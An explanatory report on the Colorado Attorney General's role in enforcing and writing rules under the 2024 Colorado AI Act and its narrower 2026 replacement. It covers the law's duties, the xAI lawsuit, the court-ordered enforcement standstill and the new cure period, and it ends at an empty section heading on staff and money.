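# The Colorado Attorney General and the Colorado AI Act

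## The powers that the 2024 law gave the Attorney General

As of early December 2026, Colorado's Attorney General has never enforced the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. The legislature replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before the original took effect. Businesses' duties under the new law begin on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Phil Weiser, who has been Attorney General throughout this period, won the election for governor in November, and voters elected Jena Griswold to succeed him as Attorney General.

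The original law, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), was the first broad US state law on software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It gave the Attorney General the sole power to enforce it, along with the power to write rules under it. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), drops much of the original text but keeps the Attorney General as the sole enforcer, as RMAI, a trade association for the debt-collection industry, told its members.

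### The office and the Consumer Protection Act

Colorado's voters elect the Attorney General, who is the state's chief legal officer and heads the Department of Law. The department's lawyers defend state agencies, handle criminal appeals and bring civil cases on behalf of the public. Its Consumer Protection Section handles cases against businesses that cheat or mislead their customers, and also took on enforcement of the AI law.

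The section mainly enforces the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, a general statute against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The statute lists many forbidden practices, and legislators can add to the list when they want the office to police something new. They did so with the 2024 Act, which became Part 17 of the statute and item (hhhh) on the list.

Normally, the Attorney General and county district attorneys can enforce the statute by bringing public cases, and individual consumers can sue for damages. The Colorado Judicial Branch explains that consumers must prove the practice caused actual damage, but the state does not have to.

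A public case starts with an investigation. Once the office has reasonable cause to believe that someone has engaged in a deceptive practice, it can ask for a written statement, under oath if it chooses (§ 6-1-107, in Justia's *2020 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2020)). It can also subpoena records. A company that keeps them outside Colorado must either bring them to a convenient place in the state or pay for officials to examine them where they are (Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-108*). The office can then ask a court for civil penalties and an injunction, which is an order to stop.

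The penalties are in § 6-1-112, most recently set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-282* (2025). The maximum is $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly, and $10,000 for violating a court order issued under the statute. "Elderly" means sixty or older, a definition also used in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1426* (2026). Each consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation, so a company that wrongs 500 people in the same way faces up to $10 million in penalties. Before 2019, the ordinary maximum was $2,000 per violation, with a cap of $500,000 on a related series of violations, according to a press release from the Colorado Attorney General (2019).

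### What the 2024 Act required

Discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was already illegal. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, wanted a way to "double check that this process actually didn't discriminate" when software helps a company hire or fire. Attorney General Weiser later quoted her in his speech *Developing a True North for Regulating AI* (2024).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classified an AI system as "high-risk" if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or terms of, education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change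 the outcome. A score that a recruiter looked at before choosing whom to interview would probably have counted, even though a person made the final decision. The Act excluded calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and fifteen other listed technologies unless they made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision.

Developers (companies that build or substantially modify AI systems) and deployers (companies that use high-risk ones) both had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful differential treatment or impact based on age, race, disability, sex or another protected trait. The Act arguably forbade no new kind of discrimination, since the definition covered only what was "unlawful", but it introduced a duty to look for discrimination in advance.

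Deployers had to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose and data, its risks of discrimination and the company's monitoring. Before a decision, deployers had to tell the person affected that a high-risk system was in use. After an adverse decision, they had to give the person the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Developers had to give deployers the information they needed to meet these requirements, including summaries of training data and known limitations.

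The law exempted deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees from the risk program and the assessments if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. They still had to give people the notices. Insurers already subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose examiners applied equivalent requirements.

### The office's powers, section by section

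**Enforcement (§ 6-1-1706).** The Attorney General had "exclusive authority" to enforce the Act. This overrode § 6-1-103, under which district attorneys normally share enforcement. The bill as introduced included the district attorneys, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2024) summary. It also had a 60-day cure period for the first year, which gave a business time to fix a violation before the state could sue, as LegiScan's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024) records. Neither provision reached the final text. Subsection (6) ruled out private lawsuits based on the Act. Subsection (2) made a violation an unfair trade practice, so the injunctions and the $20,000 penalties applied.

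**Demands for documents (§§ 6-1-1702(7) and 6-1-1703(9)).** Without filing a lawsuit, the office could require a developer to hand over the documentation meant for deployers, or a deployer to hand over its risk policy, impact assessments and supporting records. The company had up to 90 days to comply. The office ordinarily needs reasonable cause to suspect a violation before it can ask for sworn statements. The 2024 law set no such condition for these demands, so the office could have checked on a company that nobody had complained about. The documents were exempt from Colorado's open records law, and companies could mark trade secrets in them.

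This power may have been the most useful. Rejected applicants rarely know what the software did, so complaints are a poor guide to where the problems are. An impact assessment would at least have given investigators a place to start.

**Reports of discrimination (§§ 6-1-1702(5) and 6-1-1703(7)).** A deployer had to notify the Attorney General within 90 days of discovering that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had 90 days, starting when their own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or when a deployer sent them a credible report that it had. They also had to warn their other known customers.

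It is hard to know how well the notice requirement would have worked. Algorithmic discrimination was unlawful by definition, so a deployer that reported it came close to admitting a violation, and the Act gave no immunity to companies that came forward. A cautious lawyer would have had some reason to steer a client away from finding clear evidence of discrimination.

**Rules (§ 6-1-1707).** The 2024 law allowed the Attorney General to write rules as necessary to implement and enforce it, and the 2026 Act made rulemaking mandatory. The subjects listed in the 2024 law were developer documentation, notices, risk programs, impact assessments, and the two protections for defendants described below. The office could also designate additional risk management frameworks as acceptable. Its rules could have affected lawsuits too, by adding to what a company had to do before a court would presume that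 it had been careful.

### A hiring case under the Act

Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees uses software to rank job applicants, and it ranks applicants over fifty near the bottom far more often than younger ones. The Attorney General sues, alleging that the company failed to use reasonable care.

The company would first invoke the rebuttable presumption in § 6-1-1703(1). If it had complied with that section (the risk program, the yearly assessments, the notices, the appeals) and with any extra requirements in the Attorney General's rules, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care. The office could still rebut the presumption, for example with an assessment in which the company's own staff had noticed the age gap and done nothing about it. A company that had skipped the assessment would have no presumption, and the missing assessment would itself be a violation. The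 office would still have to prove that the company had not used reasonable care.

The affirmative defense in § 6-1-1706(3) was available to a company that had violated the Act and corrected the violation. If the same employer forgot to notify 40 applicants that it was using the software, it could be liable for up to $800,000 at the ordinary rate. It would escape liability if it discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or an internal review, and if it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. The company had to prove that it met these conditions. If it learned of the missing notices only from the office's investigators, the defense would fail.

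For its risk program, a deployer could look to either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. But the statute joined the two with "and" for the defense, so a company relying on them would apparently have needed both. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado’s Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024) omits the ISO standard when describing the defense, which suggests that a rule on the point would have been useful.

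Both protections applied only in cases that the Attorney General brought, so neither would have applied if an applicant had sued for age discrimination under older laws.

### One enforcer or several

The argument for a single enforcer is partly that "reasonable care" is vague. One office can give the phrase one meaning across the state, whereas twenty-odd district attorneys might arrive at several. A public office can also choose to warn before it sues. The Colorado Attorney General described doing this under the state's privacy law, using a cure period "to provide flexibility through both enforcement and education". Private plaintiffs have little reason to warn first, and one faulty notice sent to thousands of applicants could bring thousands of claims. The risk of mass claims is easy to overstate, however, because a private plaintiff under the Consumer Protection Act has to prove actual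 damage, and a missing notice often causes no measurable damage.

Enforcement, however, depended on one office's money and attention. In a fiscal note for an unrelated consumer law on veterans' benefits, legislative staff wrote that the department would review complaints and prioritize investigations within its available resources (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Complaints about AI would have joined the same queue. The Attorney General's priorities can also change with an election, and nobody else can step in if that official holds back. In April 2026, a court order binding the Attorney General was enough to halt all enforcement.

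As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* (2025) would have let the Attorney General bring claims and let individuals take complaints about developers to the state's civil rights division. A committee amended the bill so that it only changed dates.

The Attorney General's exclusive power to enforce the act limited victims of discrimination less than it might seem, because § 6-1-1706(5) left their existing legal claims intact. The arrangement was weaker at prevention, since only the Attorney General could act if a company never wrote an impact assessment.

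### The office's first steps

Weiser at first praised the Act, saying that it "sets a new standard for AI governance" in an early June 2024 press release, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*, on a co-sponsor's website, Manny for Colorado. On June 13 he joined Governor Jared Polis and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Act's principal sponsor, in an open letter promising to revise the Act. The three acknowledged that the law needed "additional clarity", The Colorado Sun (2024) reported.

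Weiser confirmed the letter in the speech of September 17, 2024, and listed its aims. The signatories wanted a tighter definition of high-risk AI and a focus on developers rather than on the companies, many of them small, that only use the software. They also wanted to move from up-front disclosure duties to traditional enforcement after the fact. This would have reduced the Attorney General's powers, because without up-front paperwork the office could demand much less from a company. A consumer's "appeal" would become a complaint to the Attorney General's office and, where relevant, to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission. The signatories also promised to look for ways to keep the state attractive to technology companies.

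Weiser, the Colorado Attorney General, was also critical in the rest of the speech. He said legislators had passed the Act very late in the session, without the long consultation that had preceded the privacy law. If existing safeguards against discrimination were sufficient, he said, it would be better not to add requirements for companies using AI. He also warned of the "risks—and even perils" of Colorado acting alone. He was publicly doubting the law's main method while preparing to enforce it, an unusual position for its sole enforcer.

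On the day of the speech, the office opened an informal round of public comments that ran until December 30, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Anti-Discrimination in AI law* (2024) page. The Colorado Department of Law named five principles to guide this round: protecting consumers, encouraging innovation, fitting in with other jurisdictions' laws, clearing up ambiguities and making compliance simple. The department asked whether "substantial factor" was clear enough, what more a company should do to earn the presumption of reasonable care, and what the benefits and burdens of reporting discrimination to state officials were. Industry groups responded, including BSA (2024), which represents business software companies and filed its comments on December 26.

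None of this was formal rulemaking, which would have required a published draft and at least one hearing. The office had also asked which problems it could solve by rule and which needed an amendment to the Act. It had published no draft rules by the time the comment round closed, and the legislature was due back in January 2025.

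## Delay, lawsuit and repeal, 2025 to May 2026

The 2024 Act was originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Legislators had all of 2025 to make the revisions that Weiser, Polis and Rodriguez had promised, but they agreed only to delay the Act.

### Two failed attempts to amend the Act

On May 5, 2025, Weiser and Polis joined Denver's mayor and three members of Congress in asking legislators to delay the Act until January 2027. They wanted time to find a solution that would not drive business out of the state, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later filed against Weiser. Legislators ended their regular session in May 2025 without revising or delaying the Act.

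Weiser was blunter on August 5, when he said, "This bill is really problematic, it needs to be fixed." The next day Polis called a special session, partly to deal with the Act.

Legislators considered two alternatives to the Act. Senate Bill 25B-004, as introduced, would have replaced most of the Act with a light set of disclosure duties. House Bill 25B-1008 included a route for complaints to the civil rights division. Legislators could not reach a consensus, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). They reduced SB 25B-004 to a delay of the Act's effective date, from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and passed it with all the Act's duties intact.

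The new date made it hard for the Attorney General to plan rulemaking. The 2026 session would end on May 13, so if legislators rewrote the Act at the last minute, the office would have about seven weeks to draft rules, publish them and hold a hearing. A start in January 2027 would have left more than seven months. Rules written earlier, for the existing text, might have become useless if legislators changed it. By late April 2026 the office had not begun formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026).

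### Opposition from Washington

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws. Colorado's was the only state AI law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Trump objected that the Act made AI models "produce false results" to avoid "a differential treatment or impact" on protected groups, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The second quotation omits the Act's word "unlawful", which meant that a gap between groups was not enough by itself to count as discrimination under the Act.

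A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump directed the US Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. He also threatened to restrict broadband funding and other grants to states with AI laws, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect consumers, but Colorado's Act was targeted even though it was part of the state's consumer protection statute.

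Weiser wanted the Act changed, but he said he would challenge the order if the administration tried to withhold money from Colorado because of the Act.

Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, for a policy statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC released a proposal on July 1, 2026, almost four months late and seven weeks after Colorado had replaced the Act. It argued that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts an AI system's answers for ideological reasons. The FTC (2026) named Colorado's law as one that appears to coerce companies into doing this. It wrote that such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a ...", meaning that federal law would override it even though Congress has never said so. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, which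 were due by July 31.

The replacement did not satisfy the FTC. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that the FTC sees no relevant difference between the two Colorado laws, because AI companies could still be liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of their products. The objection is broad, since the new law no longer has a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that the law instead provides that existing state discrimination laws apply to automated decisions.

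The FTC's proposal also assumes that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects this, citing more than a decade of research on AI systems. A hiring tool that marks down well-qualified applicants over fifty is both biased and inaccurate, so correcting the bias should make it more accurate. In other cases there may be a trade-off. Either way, a policy statement does not bind courts, so a judge would have to decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's.

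### xAI's lawsuit and the possible answers

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in Colorado's federal district court on April 9, 2026. It brought six claims and asked the court to declare the Act unconstitutional and stop Weiser from enforcing it against the company. It challenged only the duties of developers, because it did not consider itself a deployer. It also quoted Weiser's "really problematic" remark more than once, as evidence that even the official in charge of enforcement saw how much harm the Act could do.

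Weiser has not had to answer the complaint because the court suspended the deadlines. The state could answer with the arguments below, which draw on earlier court decisions and sometimes on xAI's own filing.

**Free speech.** xAI's main argument is that choosing training data and tuning a model are editorial decisions, much like a social media platform's choices about which posts to show. It argues that the duty of reasonable care would force the company to retrain or constrain Grok until its answers matched Colorado's view of fairness. The Act also exempted using AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that this exception showed the state was favoring one side of a political argument.

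The state's best answer is that the Act regulated decisions about people. It applied to Grok's output only when someone used that output to help decide, for example, who got a job or a loan. An employer who rejects older applicants can't defend the practice as speech, and getting the recommendation from software shouldn't change that. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, similarly says in its comments on the FTC proposal that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not.

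This answer works better for a résumé-ranking tool than for a general-purpose model, because changes made for hiring could also affect how the model writes essays. But xAI had another way to limit its exposure. The duty covered risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", and Grok's consumer terms already prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about people. xAI could have added an express ban to its business terms, which lack one, though it would have lost customers it wants.

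Two of xAI's arguments in the complaint are also in tension. xAI faults the Act for covering unequal results as well as intentional discrimination, but later argues that the Act adds little because federal laws on employment, housing and credit "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes".

**Required disclosures.** xAI argues that the law compelled speech by requiring developers to make statements about discrimination risks. The state would probably rely on *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to a rule requiring factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. xAI responds that its disclosures would not be advertising and that scholars disagree about how to measure bias. It also cites *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a 2025 decision by the same federal district court, to support applying the strictest test to required statements about a product's risks.

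This may be xAI's strongest claim. A summary of training data is factual, but a company has to make a contestable judgment when it writes down which risks of discrimination are "reasonably foreseeable".

**Interstate commerce.** The Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gives the example of a health care company outside the state that uses Grok in a medical decision about a visitor from Colorado. It argues that Colorado has no right to regulate that transaction.

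In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court refused to strike down a state law just because it had effects in other states. xAI relies on a footnote in the decision about laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by those "with no connection to the State". xAI does not fit that description well, since by its own account it has business customers and many registered users in Colorado. It might have a good argument about the visiting patient, but that would justify narrowing the Act's reach and leaving the rest in force.

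xAI also asks the court to weigh the burden on interstate trade against the local benefits, which it calls speculative because legislators made no findings that AI systems were discriminating. The state could point to three lawsuits that xAI itself cites. In them, plaintiffs allege bias in Workday's hiring software, State Farm's screening of insurance claims and SafeRent's screening of tenants. Allegations are not proof, but they do suggest that the problem is more than hypothetical.

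xAI objects that terms such as "reasonable care", "substantial factor" and "historical discrimination" are vague, and asks how far back "historical" reaches. It argues that an Attorney General with sole power to interpret and enforce such terms could use them against political opponents. The objection to "reasonable care" is weak, because courts have long applied that term in negligence cases. "Substantial factor" is harder to defend, since the Attorney General's own office had asked whether it was clear. Rules could have clarified the terms, but none existed.

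**Equal protection.** xAI's last claim is that the diversity exception allowed racial preferences without the justification the Constitution requires. This claim also allowed the federal government to join the case, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States intervene in an equal protection case if the US Attorney General certifies that it is of general public importance. The Justice Department asked to join on April 24. Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. The department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law.

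Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's civil rights division, said that laws requiring companies "to infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal" (Justice Department, 2026). In its complaint, the department argues more carefully that a company that must look for disparities, and may be liable for them, will adjust its system by race or sex until they disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* page reproduces the passage.

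The exception was narrower than either complaint implies. It covered systems used for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants, such as software that finds new places to advertise a job. It was optional and did not cover choosing among the people who applied. The calibration argument is more serious, but if it succeeded, it would threaten much more than Colorado's Act. Federal employment law already puts similar pressure on employers, because it can hold them liable for practices with an unjustified disparate impact.

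No court had ruled on any of these claims by November 16, 2026, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the docket.

### The order of April 27

On the day the Justice Department joined the case, Weiser and both plaintiffs asked the court to pause it because legislators might still replace the Act. StateScoop (2026) quoted the motion, in which Weiser's side said he did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the Act or any replacement until rulemaking was over.

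Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) restricts Weiser for longer than his own stated plans did, because it ties the end of the standstill to a court ruling that will come some time after the rules are final.

The order bars the Attorney General from opening investigations or starting enforcement over violations of the 2024 Act that occur during the protected period. It still matters after that Act's repeal because it also covers any law "replacing or amending" the Act that legislators enacted in the 2026 session, which includes the 2026 Act. A lawyer could argue that the 2026 Act falls outside the order because Polis signed it on May 14, the day after the session was due to end, but that argument seems weak because the parties wrote the provision with a late replacement in mind.

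The order appears to protect every business. xAI had asked for an injunction that covered only itself, but Chung prohibited enforcement of the law without limiting the prohibition to xAI. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie (2026) likewise described the order as a short-term reprieve for businesses that develop or use AI systems covered by the Act. The office can still investigate any of these companies under other laws.

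After the office finally adopts its rules, xAI has 28 days to request a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The protected period runs until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Suppose, for illustration, that the office adopts its rules on December 15, 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | The office finally adopts its rules |
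| January 1, 2027 | Businesses' duties under the 2026 Act begin |
| January 12, 2027 | xAI's deadline to request an injunction (28 days after adoption) |
| March 31, 2027 | The court denies the request (an assumed date) |
| April 14, 2027 | Last day of the protected period (14 days after the ruling) |

In this example, the Attorney General cannot take action against an employer that fails to give a required notice on February 10, even if the office learns of it in May, because the order's protection depends on when the violation happened. The order would not cover a violation on April 15. If the court granted the injunction instead, the Attorney General's powers would depend on the injunction's terms.

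Chung set no deadline for the ruling and did not say what happens if xAI never files its request. In that case the office would probably have to ask the court to lift the standstill. A new Attorney General would not change this, because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity and the order will bind Griswold too.

As of mid-November, the docket showed no request for an injunction. The only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2. Much of xAI's complaint challenges a duty that no longer exists, so xAI may also need to rewrite it, which the order allows.

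### The replacement bill

Polis convened a working group on the Act in October 2025, and it published a proposed bill on March 17, 2026. The group wanted to drop the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the bias audits and the detailed mitigation plans, and to rely mainly on notices. It also proposed a 90-day cure period and a start date of January 1, 2027.

Under the proposal, a developer would be liable for discriminatory results if a deployer used its technology as designed, but the deployer would be liable if it had modified the technology or used it in an unintended way. Polis's office said the plan had broad support from industry and consumer advocates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

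Even so, legislators were still negotiating the details on April 28, about two weeks before the end of the session, and none had introduced a bill. Titone, who had co-sponsored the 2024 Act, told Bloomberg Government that waiting until the end was "par for the course" and predicted that a rewrite would pass before the Act took effect. The rewrite, SB 26-189, did pass before then, and Polis signed it on May 14.

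Colorado's own officials had been trying to change the law well before the federal government intervened. Polis and Weiser promised a revision in June 2024, and Polis's working group started two months before the executive order. Squire Patton Boggs attributed the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration, and the lawsuit and the threat to federal grants surely made the old Act harder to defend.

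The working group was the governor's project. Weiser's clearest contribution in 2026 came in court, where he agreed not to enforce the Act. Businesses therefore faced little risk of enforcement by the Attorney General on June 30 if the negotiations failed. The replacement law's duties begin in January 2027, which also gave Weiser the delay he had asked for in May 2025.

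## The Attorney General's powers under the 2026 law

The 2026 Act passed the House 57–6 and won final approval in the Senate 34–1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page. Under the 2024 Act, the Attorney General would have had to judge whether a company took reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Under the 2026 Act, the office will instead judge, from January 1, 2027, whether the company told people that software helped decide their case and gave them a way to contest the result.

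### What the new law dropped and kept

The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* compares with the old law as follows:

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty; existing discrimination laws apply |
| Risk programs and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Given to the person affected | A prominent public notice is enough |
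| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, correction of data, appeal | Description of the software's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
| Reports of discrimination to the Attorney General | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Attorney General's demands for documents without suspicion | Allowed | No such power; companies keep records for three years |
| Deployers with fewer than fifty employees | Partly exempt | No exemption |

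The 2026 Act covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The Act no longer covers decisions about legal services, and it excludes advertising, fraud prevention and tools that only summarize information for a human reader. It also excludes chatbots that are not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and whose terms of use prohibit that use, which probably exempts the consumer version of Grok. The law may reach further than before in one respect. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a decision now only has to "relate to" a person's access to something like housing, whereas the old law required a legal or similarly significant effect.

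Developers must tell deployers what a product is for, which uses are known to be harmful, what categories of data they trained it on and what its known limitations are. They must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and notify deployers of material updates. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the product for consequential decisions.

A deployer can give the required pre-decision notice through a link or posting close to where the transaction happens, such as on a rental application page. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role. It must also explain the person's rights and how to ask for more information, including the product's name, its developer and the sources of the personal data. The statute no longer requires the principal reasons for the decision, but the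 Attorney General's office restored that requirement in its draft rules.

The person can then correct wrong data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". They can also ask for meaningful human review by someone who is trained, has authority to override the decision, looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the software's output. The deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The old test, technical feasibility, was probably harder to use as an excuse, since a review can be feasible and still cost more than a business wants to spend.

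The 2026 law makes accommodations for some industries. Hospitals and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt, except when they make employment decisions. Lenders can rely on the notices that federal credit law already requires if those notices also satisfy the 2026 law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes such accommodations as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 Act, although that Act already included one for insurers.

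### Enforcement and the cure period

The Attorney General remains the only enforcer of the law, so a tenant who never receives a disclosure can complain to the office but cannot sue over the omission.

If the Attorney General considers a cure possible, they must send the business a notice of violation before suing. The business has 60 days from receiving the notice to fix the problem, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. The Act does not define a cure. For example, a landlord who misses the 30-day deadline for a disclosure can still send it late, but the Attorney General decides whether late compliance is good enough to justify a cure period.

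*SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026) described the Senate's version of the bill as barring civil penalties after a business cures a violation but still allowing an injunction against future violations. The signed text contains neither provision. It allows a suit if the business fails to cure, so a business that cures in time can argue that the Attorney General can no longer sue over the violation.

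The Attorney General can skip the cure period after showing that a business violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. The Act doesn't define either word. If a fault in an employer's email system stops 500 disclosures from going out, the employer has committed 500 violations, but it is unclear whether it has violated the Act "repeatedly." If it has, large businesses would rarely get a cure period. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the Attorney General's office to limit both words to "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance" and to leave out isolated errors. That would help a business that forgot one letter, but the email fault could be described as either systemic or isolated.

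If the office finds another violation during a case, the court can treat a cure within 60 days of written notice as a reason to reduce the penalty.

All of these cure provisions expire on January 1, 2030, after which the Attorney General can sue without warning. The same subsection requires the office to report to legislators each January, starting in 2028, on the cases it has filed and the cure periods it has offered. That requirement also expires, so unless legislators extend it, they will get reports in 2028 and 2029 but none on how the office enforces the law once it no longer has to offer a cure.

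### A deposit set by a risk score

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, give the example of a tenant who has to pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one. Software had scored the tenant 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of property damage, based on rental history and credit score. Suppose the landlord made this decision on June 1, 2027, without sending a disclosure, and the federal court's enforcement standstill had ended by then.

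The disclosure was due by July 1. The tenant may not know that, or even that a score exists, because the letter that would have revealed it never came. In this case, a neighbor mentions paying only one month's rent, and the tenant complains to the Attorney General's office in mid-July.

The office must first show that the Act applies. A residential lease is covered, and the score clearly affected the deposit. But worse terms count as an adverse outcome only if they are reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny a person's access, or otherwise fundamentally alter it, compared with the terms for similar people. The landlord would argue that the tenant paid and moved in. The office could reply that an extra month's rent up front is enough to keep many people out of an apartment, and its draft rules treat the higher deposit as an adverse outcome. A court could rule for either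 side, depending on the amount and the tenant's finances.

To confirm the violation, the office can subpoena the records that the landlord must keep for three years. If the landlord receives a notice of violation on September 1, the cure period runs until October 31.

If the landlord sends the disclosure by then and offers correction and human review, the case will probably end without a penalty. The tenant may still have to pay the second month's rent, since the Act does not cap deposits or forbid landlords from using risk scores. If the rental history belonged to someone else, the tenant can have it corrected and ask a person to reconsider the deposit. The Act does not require the landlord to correct the risk score.

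If the landlord does nothing, the Attorney General can sue from November 1, seeking an injunction and up to $20,000 per violation. If the landlord failed to give 30 tenants the disclosures they were owed, the maximum would be $600,000. If emails showed that the landlord knowingly ignored the requirement, the office would not have needed to offer the 60 days.

### Discrimination claims

If the software gives disabled tenants higher risk scores, a disclosure would not fix that. The landlord could comply with every duty the Attorney General enforces and still use the scores. The tenant's remedy is a claim under existing law, mainly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act.

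The 2026 Act does not list who may bring such claims. Like the 2024 Act, it preserves existing rights and remedies, so people who could already sue over a discriminatory lease still can. Complying with the 2026 Act is not a defense to such a suit, and a landlord cannot escape liability by blaming the software.

A new provision requires courts to allocate fault between the deployer and the developer according to each one's share. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way that the developer intended, marketed, configured or otherwise provided for, and the product materially influenced the decision. A company that sells software for planning repairs would not be liable under this section if a landlord used it to choose tenants.

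If a court awarded a tenant $100,000 and found the landlord 70% at fault, the landlord's share would be $70,000 and the developer's $30,000. Davis Polk describes this liability as not joint and several, meaning the tenant could not collect the full amount from one of them. But the law's text creates no joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so whether the tenant could do so may depend on the discrimination law behind the claim.

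The Act also voids contract clauses that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discrimination. A large software company therefore cannot require small landlords to cover its share. Developers and deployers can still buy insurance. Holland & Knight told businesses to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

### Which rules the office must write

The Act requires the Attorney General to adopt rules on two subjects by January 1, 2027. The first, under section 6-1-1704(4), is the disclosures a company must make after an adverse outcome. These rules may set out what the company has to reveal about personal data, how it should describe the software's role, and how the disclosures fit with notices under other laws. They may also include examples for particular industries. The second subject, under section 6-1-1705(3), is correction of data and human review.

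Under § 6-1-1706(5), the office may also write rules on the rest of the Act, including presumptions, examples and objective indicators for "materially influence". How it clarifies that phrase may be its most important choice, because the phrase determines which software the law covers. For every rule, the office must give public notice, accept written comments and hold at least one hearing.

The mandatory rulemaking provisions took effect when Governor Polis signed the Act, but § 6-1-1706(5) does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The Attorney General's office therefore had reason to look for other authority for any optional rules it wrote in 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* statement also relies on the rulemaking section of the 2024 Act, which apparently remains on the books until the replacement takes effect.

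Under the same reading, the 2024 Act's duties may have formally started on June 30, 2026, because Section 5 of the bill delays most of the replacement until January 1, 2027, and sets no earlier date for repealing the old text. The court order left those duties without practical force.

Under the signed text, the 2026 Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, whether or not the Attorney General has completed the required rulemaking. Section 5 gives the date and applies the Act to consequential decisions made on or after it, and no provision makes the date depend on the rules. The Colorado Attorney General gives the same date without qualification, but Davis Polk writes that the Act takes effect then "provided" the rulemaking is complete. If the office missed its deadline, businesses would still have to send disclosures, working from the statute alone, though late rules would prolong the enforcement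 standstill.

### Staff and money

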